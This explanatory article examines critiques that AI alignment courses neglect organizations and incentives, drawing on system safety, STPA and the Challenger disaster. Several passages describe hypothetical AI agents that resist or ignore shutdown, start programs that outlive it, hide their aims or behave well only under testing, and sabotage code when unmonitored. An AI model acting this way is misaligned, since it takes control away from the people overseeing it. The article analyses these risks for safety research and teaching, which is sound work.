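# The critique that AI alignment courses neglect organizations, incentives and deployment

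## What alignment courses are and what the critics say

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. People can study it in university courses, student-run reading groups, and online programmes. Any of these counts as an alignment course if alignment is its main subject, though the title is often "AI safety".

Scholars of safety engineering and of technology in society have criticized the thinking behind such courses. They argue that harm from AI also comes from the companies that build it, competition between them, the organizations that use it, and weak outside oversight. Applied to teaching, the objection is that students who learn only about the model get a lopsided picture of the danger and are poorly prepared for many of the jobs that deal with it.

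### Two ways for a goal to go wrong

Engineers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. Training scores what the system does and adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the rule that gives the scores is called the reward function, and the system's learned way of choosing actions is called its policy.

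A reward function is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, and it can be a bad one. Suppose a designer wants a tidy office and rewards a robot for each piece of litter it drops into a bin. The robot can score very well by tipping the bin out and filling it again. The fault is in the goal the designer specified, not in the training. In his late 2022 syllabus, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Richard Ngo calls this outer misalignment, or reward misspecification.

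Inner misalignment, also called goal misgeneralization, can arise even when the reward function is right. For example, if a program is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and every maze in training has a green sign over the exit, the program may learn to head for green signs. Nobody notices until someone moves the sign and the program goes to it instead of the exit. Ngo explains that the reward function shapes the policy during training, but the policy does not use it while carrying out a task. Whatever drives the policy's choices therefore only needs to have matched the reward on the training examples. He compares this to evolution, which left humans caring about stand-ins for genetic fitness instead of fitness itself.

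Two further ideas make these faults alarming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal would give a very capable system a reason to seek power and resources. Other researchers add that a system with the wrong goal might behave well during training because its trainers are watching.

This material focuses on a single AI, as does the definition that Ngo sets for discussion. Under that definition, which comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition doesn't mention companies or regulators. Critics object to this agent-centric framing, which treats AI safety mainly as a matter of one AI agent's goals, reasoning and behaviour.

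Some people use the word "alignment" more broadly. *The problem with the word alignment* lists six different problems that people in the field call "the alignment problem". One is getting an advanced agent to learn a human utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and another is ensuring that AI systems lead to good outcomes for society in the long run. A course on the second problem would have to cover institutions from the start. Alignment is also only one part of AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) places it beside control, which means constraining harmful behaviour, and interpretability, which means examining a model's inner workings.

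Some alignment research already describes alignment as a property of a system. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a literature review, counts 32 papers that define alignment through safety constraints and notes that they often treat it this way. But the "system" in these papers is mostly the model and its defences, and the property is that the model keeps refusing harmful requests when users try to trick it. The papers are therefore weaker evidence of a broad outlook than the word "system" suggests.

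### The kinds of course and their common ancestor

University courses for credit are the most demanding kind. Boaz Barak announced Harvard's CS 2881 in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which included a homework assignment that Harvard and MIT students had to submit to apply. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he describes how a group of students presents its own small experiment at each lecture. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) looked at courses from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon and found a common sequence in which students learn how models work, then study safety concepts such as robustness, interpretability and alignment, and then design tests and analyse failures. The paper describes its scan as illustrative, so it cannot show how common this pattern is.

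Student reading groups require less of participants. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), for example, runs for eight weeks in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants, who assign no work between meetings.

BlueDot Impact runs the best-known online programmes. It is a non-profit that grew out of Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. BlueDot Impact says it was founded in 2022 and has trained about 5,000 people, including those who took its courses on policy and biosecurity.

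Many of the reading groups and online courses grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online programme that the Cambridge group was running in 2021. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a very wide range of tasks about as well as people.) Ngo designed the curriculum, and in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* he reported around 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the latest round. Participants read for eight weeks, met in groups of four to six for an hour and a half each week, and finished with a project. Ngo put the whole reading list online, with exercises and discussion questions, so most of the work of starting a new group was already done.

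Other groups quickly adopted Ngo's curriculum. The Harvard and MIT student groups rewrote it so that participants did all the reading during the meeting, and they recommended their version to other groups in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*. Participants at Harvard rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average rating of how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 to 7.4 on the same scale, but about 40% of participants dropped out, and the organizers attributed part of the rise to who stayed. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) listed Ngo's curriculum as ready-made material, next to a companion curriculum on governance. MIT AI Alignment's summer 2026 programme still has separate units on outer and inner alignment.

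### Who the critics are

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, including its people and management. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. Nancy Leveson pioneered the discipline, and Roel Dobbe has brought her work into the debate on AI. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) introduces it to people who have to safeguard AI systems, and his *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) is a reply to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment written for governments.

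*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard measure of classifier performance, makes the complaint more bluntly. It argues that most AI safety research tries to make components more reliable, sets stricter performance requirements for them, or goes through auditing rituals that nobody has shown to lead to safe outcomes. The paper counts alignment among the performance requirements. It favours organizational remedies, including senior posts for safety staff and incentives for relentless critics.

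None of these three works is a critique of courses. Dobbe writes for practitioners and policymakers, and *Unsafe at any AUC* is about research and industrial practice. The claim that an alignment course repeats the researchers' mistake is an inference. It is a fair guess, since courses tend to pass on what a field's researchers do, but a teacher can also correct for those habits.

System safety also has its own AI courses. The University of Southern California held *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)* over five days in March 2026 for engineers and managers who develop or accept systems that contain machine learning. Its intended student already knows system safety and needs to learn about AI, while the reverse is true of a computer science student on an alignment course.

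Sociotechnical researchers study technology together with the people, organizations and rules that shape what it does. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a statement of their view published in *Science* in 2023 as governments were setting research priorities, calls the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argues that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) brings together two more specific objections from earlier writers. The first is that the profit motive turns alignment work into product development. The second is that many accidents result from ordinary decisions about design, data and how a company delivers its model to customers, rather than from unexpected behavior that emerges from the model. Both papers are about research and policy.

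Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues come closer to discussing education in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how a community forms around AI safety through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company. They focus on how the community spreads its convictions, and the syllabus is at most one of the ways it does so.

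The remaining critics work on alignment themselves and worry about competition. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to fellow researchers, Krueger (2023) pointed out that safety costs money and everyone shares the benefit, so no single developer has reason to pay for enough of it. He also argued that progress on alignment can make matters worse for a time. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better one is useful enough to sell and still not trustworthy. Its developer takes the profit while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. Krueger asked his colleagues for more technical work in support of governance, but did not discuss courses.

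Only a handful of writers address training directly, and they disagree about what is missing:

- *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* makes the case that people who want to do something other than research have too few routes into the field.
- MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that its summer 2023 scholars wrote good research plans but were much worse at explaining how the research would reduce risk. It responded with weekly discussion groups on strategy.
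- In *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, a teacher preparing to give a course for the fourth time recommends stressing work on both alignment and governance. The reason is morale: students may otherwise conclude that disaster is inevitable.
- Tan and colleagues have the opposite worry to the system-safety scholars. University courses in Japan, they find, lean towards ethics and general literacy and give students too little practice in technical safety work.

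BlueDot Impact has made perhaps the most telling criticism of its own courses. In 2025 it judged that they "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming" and, after more than 50 interviews with experts, began to rebuild them around several independent layers of defence. Governance and technical safety became parallel tracks, alongside tracks on strategy and defensive engineering. BlueDot now offers a wider range of material, but a student on the technical track may still see little of what the other tracks cover.

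### The critique as three claims

Put together and pointed at courses, the criticism comes to this:

1. Alignment courses present safety as a property of one model.
2. This hides important causes of harm.
3. Graduates are therefore less able to do standards, assurance and governance work.

Standards work means writing down the requirements a system must meet, assurance means producing and checking evidence that it meets them, and governance covers the rules and institutions around both. The argument combines an account of harm, mostly from people who write about research and policy, with evidence on professional skills, mostly from outside alignment. Each of its claims can be false even if the others are true, although the word "therefore" suggests that each follows from the last.

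Some courses plainly do not present safety as a property of one model. Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, calls safety "more than just a machine learning problem" in his course and textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which draws on engineering and economics. The student group AI Safety USC covers alignment and governance in a single curriculum. The critics' claim about courses therefore cannot hold for all of them, and what matters is how many it fits and how closely. Even if it fitted none, organizations and incentives could still cause as much harm as the critics believe.

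The claim about hidden causes holds only if organizational causes account for a good deal of harm and courses keep students from seeing them. The critics offer evidence for the first condition. On the second, a course can leave out a topic without teaching that it doesn't matter. Heart surgery courses have no session on hospital budgets, but students don't conclude that budgets are unimportant.

Ngo's curriculum shows how hard it is to tell whether a course neglects a subject or leaves it to another course. Governance had one week in 2021 and shared a week with two other topics by late 2022, but the organizers ran a separate governance course at the same time. The optional readings included an essay on disasters that arise from failures of coordination. In one exercise, students consider what keeps profit-seeking companies from catastrophic misbehaviour, but the companies serve as an analogy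 for AI systems that seek influence, not as a cause of harm in their own right. The Harvard and MIT adaptation then dropped governance altogether. A student who took only that course, under the name "AI safety", could easily assume that it covered the whole field. Finding out whether students do assume this would require asking them at the end of the course, since a reading list is not enough to tell.

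The claim about graduates could be false even if the other two are true. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on people who do responsible-AI work in companies, reports widespread gaps in knowledge and many calls to change what universities teach. It also describes practitioners who learn the work on the job from mentors and colleagues. If employers can teach these skills quickly, a narrow course does its graduates little harm. The studies also cover people who work in responsible AI generally, so the findings may not apply to alignment graduates.

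Graduates could also be badly prepared because their courses rarely assess professional skills, a problem separate from the agent-centric framing. Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, mapped six courses on subjects such as fairness, responsible AI and human-centred design. All six covered harm to society, but they seldom explicitly assessed professional skills such as communication and reasoning about the interests of the people affected. The evidence is limited, since the study is a work in progress that covers only six courses, none of them on alignment. If the pattern is general, though, adding a few weeks on organizations to an alignment syllabus would not by itself prepare students for assurance work.

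## Why system-safety scholars place safety in the whole system

The claim that alignment courses hide important causes of harm rests largely on an argument from system safety:

1. An accident can happen even when every component works as its designers specified.
2. Safety therefore depends on how the components interact as well as on how good each one is.
3. So no finding about an AI model alone can show that a system containing it is safe.

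Leveson developed this argument for aircraft, spacecraft and other engineered systems, and Dobbe extended it to AI. Any lesson for teachers is an inference from their work.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally judged the safety of a complicated machine by estimating how likely each component is to fail, then combining the estimates into a figure for the whole machine. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out that this only works if components behave the same way together as they do alone, and if failures are random enough to have a probability. Older electromechanical machines met these conditions closely enough, but systems full of software do not, because software allows far more complicated interactions and neither software nor people fail at random.

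One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

A less harmful example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. When the ferries docked, the rental cars would not start, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

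These cases show that such accidents happen, but not how common they are. Leveson makes a stronger claim in her book *Engineering a Safer World*, which Dobbe quotes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. She writes that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

The same thing could happen with an AI system. Suppose an online shop lets a coding agent change the programs and data on its live systems. The shop's storage is nearly full, so an engineer tells the agent to delete every file that nobody has opened in the past three months. The agent does so, and the deleted files include all the shop's backups, which nobody opens unless something goes wrong. That night lightning destroys the main servers, and the shop permanently loses its order records.

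Each component did its job, and the trouble came from how they interacted. The agent followed its instruction, the permission system allowed what someone had set it to allow, and the monitoring tool recorded the deletions for the safety team to read in the morning.

Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts of a system interact. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) asks engineers to shift from making components more reliable to controlling these interactions by enforcing constraints on what the whole system does. Air traffic control is an example. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft might arrive at Heathrow at 5 pm, however well each one flew. Leveson's idea of control also includes physical design, laws and a workplace culture in which people report problems.

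Dobbe's clearest AI example is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will happen. Developers can adjust the model to make its forecasts less biased, but officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests become training data for the next model. This feedback loop brings the bias back, and a test of the model's outputs would not find it because the loop runs outside the model.

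If safety depends on interactions, the same output can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. The agent's deletions would have done no damage at a company that kept a second set of backups elsewhere. Examining only the agent would not reveal this difference. For this reason, Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* objects to how the International AI Safety Report defines safety and systems. The report treats safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and its definition of a system includes models, interfaces and filters but leaves out the people who use them.

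### Why reliability is a different thing

A component is reliable if it consistently meets its specification. Leveson holds that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and Dobbe gives an AI example for each half of the claim.

Dobbe uses facial recognition to argue that accuracy is not sufficient for safety. The technology has become steadily more accurate, but a malicious user can use it to single out members of a minority, and greater accuracy makes that use more harmful. Unlike in the Mars lander case, the user intends the harm, so it counts as a safety problem only if safety includes protecting people from those who run the system. Dobbe intends that broad meaning, but a reader who doesn't share it will find the example of the ferries more persuasive.

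He argues that an AI's output need not be correct for the whole system to be safe, and gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. A wrong forecast may cost an airline money, but it seldom endangers a flight, because crews get updated measurements during the flight and pilots are trained for sudden weather changes.

This second example depends on the rest of the system catching the error in time, a condition that Dobbe mentions only briefly. Pilots have independent instruments and usually some warning, but an engineer has neither when an agent deletes files in seconds. A model doesn't need to be highly reliable where other safeguards are good, but its own behaviour matters more as those safeguards get weaker and slower.

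Dobbe also says that people in the field mistake AI safety for model reliability. That fairly describes work on making a model refuse dangerous requests more consistently, but it fits the core of an alignment course less well. The litter-collecting robot that tips out its bin and refills it is reliable, but its designer rewarded the wrong thing. Outer misalignment is therefore a flawed requirement, the kind of error Leveson blames for most software accidents. Alignment courses already teach this lesson, one of her main ones, though they usually apply it to a single component. The lander's software also had a flawed requirement, but an engineer could find the flaw only by knowing how the legs behaved.

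### STPA, worked through on the coding agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding hazards before they cause an accident. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and identify what could cause them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent that can change the code of the company that developed it. They based their description of a generic company on documents published by AI developers. Most of their analysis also applies to the shop.

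Losses are the outcomes that the people responsible for a system refuse to accept. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including lost revenue, leaked trade secrets and the loss of human control over the company's code. The shop would list the permanent loss of its order records.

A hazard is a state of the system itself. In the shop, the hazard is the lack of a usable backup. The lightning does not count as a hazard because the shop has no control over it. Defining hazards this way directs attention to what designers can change. The shop has at least two of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues identify: the agent has more permissions than its task needs, and it works too fast for anyone to notice a mistake and step in.

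The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. Here, the shop must always have a backup that it can restore. If it ever lacks one, a second constraint requires it to detect this and make a new backup before the agent deletes anything else.

The analyst next draws the control structure. This is a diagram of the people, organizations and machines that constrain the system, with commands running down and feedback running up. Carlucci and colleagues put three controllers in theirs:

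- a safety team, which can shut the agent down or replace its output with that of a more trusted model;
- a software engineer, who can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down;
- the agent, which writes code and runs commands on the company's machines.

The agent appears as both a controller and something controlled. A fuller diagram would extend beyond the company. In his talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) counts regulators and elected officials among the controllers, and budget cuts among the disturbances they have to withstand.

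Dobbe lists what any controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when this process model is wrong. The engineer in the shop, for example, thought that unopened files were useless. The safety team had the power to stop the agent but could not observe what it was doing until the next morning.

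With the diagram finished, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has a fixed list of four ways. In the shop they might look like this:

- Nobody gives a command that the system needs. The agent starts deleting backups and the safety team does not shut it down.
- Somebody gives a command that does harm. The team shuts the agent down while it is moving a file, after it has deleted the old copy and before it has written the new one.
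- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The team shuts the agent down once the last backup has gone.
- The command stops too soon or goes on too long. The engineer bans all deletions, then lifts the ban before anyone has checked what is missing.

Carlucci and colleagues offer two general explanations for a shutdown that comes too late. The team may see the problem at once but have to wait for approval, or a warning may sit unread in a queue. These problems need different remedies, since a faster approval rule doesn't help when nobody has read the warning. Their other scenarios include overseers who have stopped checking because the agent has always done well, and staff who know they should stop it but would suffer for doing so. Sometimes the shutdown comes on time but fails because the agent has started other programs that keep running without it.

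An STPA of this kind lists what could go wrong but provides little evidence about which problems will occur. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, checked them, and then used a separate instance of the model to condense them into about 30 general ones. They acknowledge that other analysts might draw the system differently, and they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs at a real company. They also decline to rank the hazards, because there is no public data on how often such things happen, so the shop would still have to decide what to fix first.

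### What a lesson on model goals would find instead

A lesson on model goals would cover what the agent was trying to do and how its training led to that, while an analyst using STPA would ask who could have prevented the damage and what stopped them. The table applies both approaches to variations on the storage job.

| What goes wrong | A lesson on model goals | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes the backups for rubbish | Finds little, because the agent was trying to help | The agent had permission to delete backups, and nobody checked its plan |
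| Training rewarded the agent for freeing space, so it knowingly deletes valuable files | Outer misalignment: the reward function left out what the files were worth | The same excess permission, and an engineer with a false picture of the agent |
| The agent behaves well only when it expects a check | A hidden goal, and a training process that failed to reveal it | Overseers who rely on feedback that the agent can influence |
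| An analyst spots the deletions but must wait for a manager's approval to stop them | Finds nothing | An approval rule that makes the shutdown too slow |
| The shop installs a more capable agent and keeps the old limits | May find that the new agent can do more damage | Safeguards that no longer match the agent's abilities |

The honest mistake in the top row is the most awkward case for an alignment course. An agent that deletes the backups by mistake is still trying to do what the engineer wants, so it counts as aligned under the definition in Ngo's curriculum. A teacher could discuss the mistake as a failure of competence, but the definition would not prompt anyone to ask about permissions or approval rules.

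The lesson on goals has an advantage in the second row. A limit on permissions would save the backups whatever the agent's motives were. The shop would find that limit by using STPA, but the analysis would not explain why the agent keeps destroying valuable things. If the shop gave the same agent control of its prices or advertising, the bad reward function could cause different damage, and the shop would need new limits to contain it. Someone who understands the reward function can predict trouble in settings that nobody has analysed yet.

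Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of a model's abilities, alignment or tendencies would have revealed none of their findings. They argued this from the nature of the findings and did not run such tests. The claim is plainly right about approval delays and unread warnings. But in one of their scenarios, an agent ignores an order to stop because it prioritizes finishing its task, and a tester could look for that tendency in the agent itself. Their evidence better supports what they say elsewhere, that their methods complement work on models.

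The evidence that STPA finds hazards better than other methods is also weaker than its advocates suggest. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found, and many others. But they developed the method, and the comparisons are with older engineering techniques rather than with research on AI models.

### Insufficient is not the same as unimportant

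The system-safety argument shows that evidence about a model can never be enough by itself to establish safety, just as good brakes do not guarantee a safe journey. But brakes are still worth checking, and the argument does not show that evidence about models matters less than evidence about organizations.

Evidence about a model is also better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. If testers find that an agent sabotages code whenever it detects no monitoring, the shop has good reason to refuse it write access, even before anyone draws a control structure. The shop still has to examine its permissions and backups if the testers find no sabotage.

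STPA itself depends on knowledge of the model. Carlucci and colleagues list a mismatch between safeguards and the agent's real abilities as one hazard, and they require that safeguards always at least match those abilities. To meet this constraint, a company has to find out what the agent can do, including anything it might conceal during tests. Finding that out is a job for the researchers whose work alignment courses teach.

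The agent's speed makes the dependence stronger. Another of their constraints requires overseers to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can carry it out. When they can't, the company has to slow the agent down or hold its output until someone has checked it. Either measure gives up some of the speed the company wanted from the agent, so the company will face pressure to trust the model instead.

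These arguments suggest that a course covering only the model leaves its students without a method, such as STPA, for finding the failures in the fourth row of the table. Leveson and Thomas wrote their handbook partly for use in classes, so teaching material already exists. The argument gives no reason to remove lessons on goals to make room for STPA. The study by Carlucci and colleagues grew out of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which suggests that at least one alignment training programme has room for system safety.

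### Whether a control structure can represent an agent with its own goals

The main concern of alignment courses is an agent with a goal of its own, and "unreliable component" is a poor description of such an agent. A faulty sensor gives bad readings whether or not anyone relies on them, but an agent with its own goal might give them only when they help it. It could also behave well under test, hide the evidence of what it does later and resist being shut down.

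Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to fit such agents into a control structure. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They placed the AI inside the controlled process, with a human controller above it, and described misalignment as an error in the human's process model. In both outer and inner misalignment, the human wrongly believes that the AI pursues the intended goal, and tests before release don't reveal the error. Their list of factors also includes an AI that recognizes when it is being tested and hides its real aims, and one that obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its goals.

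So a control structure can represent an agent with its own objectives, and doing so is useful in practice. The diagram shows that good behaviour in tests is a form of feedback, and that the agent has some influence over it. The shop would then want a log of deletions that the agent cannot edit. It would also want a way to cut off the agent's access from outside, because Carlucci and colleagues warn that some shutdown procedures only work if the program cooperates. STPA suits the problem better than methods built on failure rates because, as *RL-STPA* (2026) notes, it is a worst-case analysis, so it does not have to assume that bad behaviour is random.

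The diagram doesn't explain where the agent's goals come from. The shop can note that the agent may have a different goal, but it can't learn from the diagram how likely this is, how to detect it or how to train an agent without the problem. Barrett and colleagues accept this limit and say that their framework does not try to address alignment. *RL-STPA* identifies another difficulty, which affects any trained system, whatever its goals. The steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them for a policy that a neural network has learned. Nobody wrote that policy down, so an analyst can't read it to see how the agent will decide.

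A very capable agent might also outwit the people above it in the diagram. Barrett and colleagues reply that people have used STPA where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, as when a chief executive runs an organization of thousands. They concede the comparison is loose, since AI may differ from a workforce in its speed and in the scale on which it can deceive. Their framework may or may not work for such an AI, and they say nobody can have evidence on this yet.

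They also consider the possibility that no control structure could contain the most advanced systems. They suggest that drawing one might still be worthwhile, because it could show designers that they should not build the system at all. But designers would need to know a great deal about the agent to see that every structure fails, and much of that knowledge would have to come from studying the model.

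### Is "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron?

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe goes further than the three-step argument and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents, can do a wide range of tasks. Dobbe starts from Leveson's view that a claim that software is safe means nothing without the context in which the software runs. A general-purpose model is meant for more contexts than anyone can list.

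Dobbe also draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so designers keep adding to it until nobody fully understands what it should and should not do. He regards large generative models as the extreme case, because even their developers cannot explain their inner workings. Companies then build products on models that other companies made, which separates the people who shape the model from the people who know the hospital or shop where it will run.

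Taken literally, the conclusion does not follow, because a safety claim without a context is incomplete rather than contradictory. Nobody can say whether a rope is strong enough without knowing the load, but plenty of ropes are strong enough for what people hang on them. Once the shop has decided which files the agent may touch, who checks its work and where the backups are, there is a definite system to assess, even though the model could also be used for unrelated tasks.

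Dietterich's view is similar to Dobbe's but allows for this reply. Safety engineers normally begin by defining the conditions in which a system has to work, called its operational design domain. He says general-purpose AI has no such domain, except in narrow applications. This exception is large because a company can choose to make its application narrow.

People are also a problem for the literal claim. As Barrett and colleagues observe, humans and AI systems are both hard to see inside, and people are extremely general-purpose. Airlines still employ them, but in jobs with tight procedures and colleagues who check the work. Dobbe could answer that airlines have had a century to learn how pilots go wrong, whereas developers may replace an AI model before anyone has learned its faults. Dietterich similarly worries that frequent changes in the technology keep altering both the system and the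 harm it could do, while the organizations and rules that should control it are still poorly developed.

Dobbe's argument is more cautious than his headline. He writes that general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe "in some ways", and that in many safety-critical settings it may be more logical to use a simpler model or another solution. This is sensible engineering advice. The shop, for instance, could replace its agent with a short script that can only empty a folder of temporary files. The advice still allows general-purpose models where a company can limit what they do and recover from their mistakes. It also means that a developer cannot certify a model as safe for every customer, since much of the evidence would have to come from each customer's own permissions, staff and backups.

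## Safety culture inside AI laboratories

The shop chose its agent's permissions, but it had no part in deciding to sell the agent. Suppose, a week before release, a tester at the company that trained the agent sees it delete files she had told it to keep. Someone has to decide whether her result matters, whether to delay the release and whether to tell customers. Those decisions depend on the company's safety culture, which is its shared habits and norms for handling risk, warnings and mistakes.

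A course about models could teach a tester to design a test and interpret the result, but it would be less likely to teach her what happens to the result afterwards. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs ask what use a benchmark or security audit is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. They are writing about AI safety research and industry, so applying their question to courses is an inference.

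### Six lessons from past disasters

Kroll and his co-authors draw six lessons from studies of past disasters, and they think AI developers have yet to learn them.

- Organizations underestimate risk, often because each department knows only part of the danger. The developers of an American healthcare program used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. They had worried about bias, but they overlooked that Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated those patients' needs. An AI company makes a similar mistake when it treats a good benchmark score as proof of safety.
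- Incentives favour other things, as they did at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. AI companies reward releases and growth, and their safety reviewers have no power to block a product.
- Permanent rush uses up safety margins. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to get it back into service sooner, and later lost it in an accident. In AI, companies hurry out trial versions that other people then rely on as infrastructure.
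- Staff learn not to bring bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rising rates helped to cause the bank's collapse. In AI companies, research on harms gets pushed aside or goes through the lawyers and the press office.
- Safe components can form an unsafe system, as the Mars lander's did. AI companies add a filter or a second model to check the first, and treat safety as settled.
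- Organizations shift responsibility onto operators and users. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, the blame falls on the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake.

There is little evidence for the AI half of this list. *Unsafe at any AUC* has a table with a column on how each lesson appears in AI systems, but that column cites no sources. The best-documented examples elsewhere in the paper are the healthcare program and Meta, whose former employee Frances Haugen testified that it ignored its own research on Instagram and teenage girls' mental health. Neither example is about developing the general-purpose models that alignment courses discuss.

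Studies of people who work on responsible AI offer better support, since some of these people report that their employers' structures and incentives get in the way. Kroll and his co-authors say such studies broadly validate the six lessons, but the studies show only that staff meet these obstacles, not that the obstacles cause accidents. Several of the lessons also apply to almost any company. Nearly every office has deadlines and poor communication, so a student who learned only to spot these would expect accidents everywhere.

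### Who knew about Challenger's seals

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a much more detailed example of how an organization can know about a danger and go ahead anyway. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. It broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas at a joint in one of its booster rockets.

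The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. The engineers made their case by telephone to NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Several of the engineers later described the call to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986.

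Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold would harden the rings and slow their movement into place. He compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he couldn't, although he had been trying to get the data since October. One NASA manager said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

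Thiokol's staff then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove that it wasn't, and couldn't.

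The warning got weaker as it went up through NASA, and it never reached the people with final authority over the launch:

| Person | What he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol engineer | Far more soot had leaked past a seal on the coldest flight than on a warm one | Objected until he thought nobody was listening; the managers did not ask for his view when they decided |
| Robert Lund, Thiokol vice-president | The engineers' whole case, since he had presented their conclusion | Changed his recommendation |
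| Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager | The case against launching, but not what Thiokol's staff said in private | Called the shuttle programme manager that night about rough seas that might cost NASA some parachutes, and did not mention the seals |
| William Lucas, director of the NASA centre where Mulloy worked | Some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold | Accepted that the two sides had settled the matter, and told nobody higher up because that was not his reporting channel |
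| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Nothing about the dispute | Went ahead with the launch |

Mulloy argued in his defence that the launch broke no formal rule and that he and Thiokol had resolved the issue at the proper level. The Presidential Commission blamed poor communication and concluded that the launch would very probably not have happened if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Lucas testified that he would have objected had he known how many engineers were opposed, though this was much easier to say after the disaster.

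### How a known fault became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan also expected to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she was looking for an organization that had broken its own rules, and the commission's report seemed to describe one. After reading records in the National Archives, she concluded instead that the Challenger launch was a mistake by people who were following the rules. She called the process behind it the normalization of deviance, in which people accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

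*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), a summary of Vaughan's research written for wildland firefighters, describes how engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings. They had expected no damage. When they found some, they judged it acceptable because a second ring would back up the first, and that judgement became the precedent for later flights.

The signs of danger were also easy to misread. Several undamaged flights would follow a damaged one, suggesting that the engineers had fixed the problem. The worst damage came after three unusually cold nights in January 1985, but nobody hurried to collect temperature data because such weather seemed unlikely to return. By the middle of that year the shuttle's O-rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this regularity as a sign that they understood the joint.

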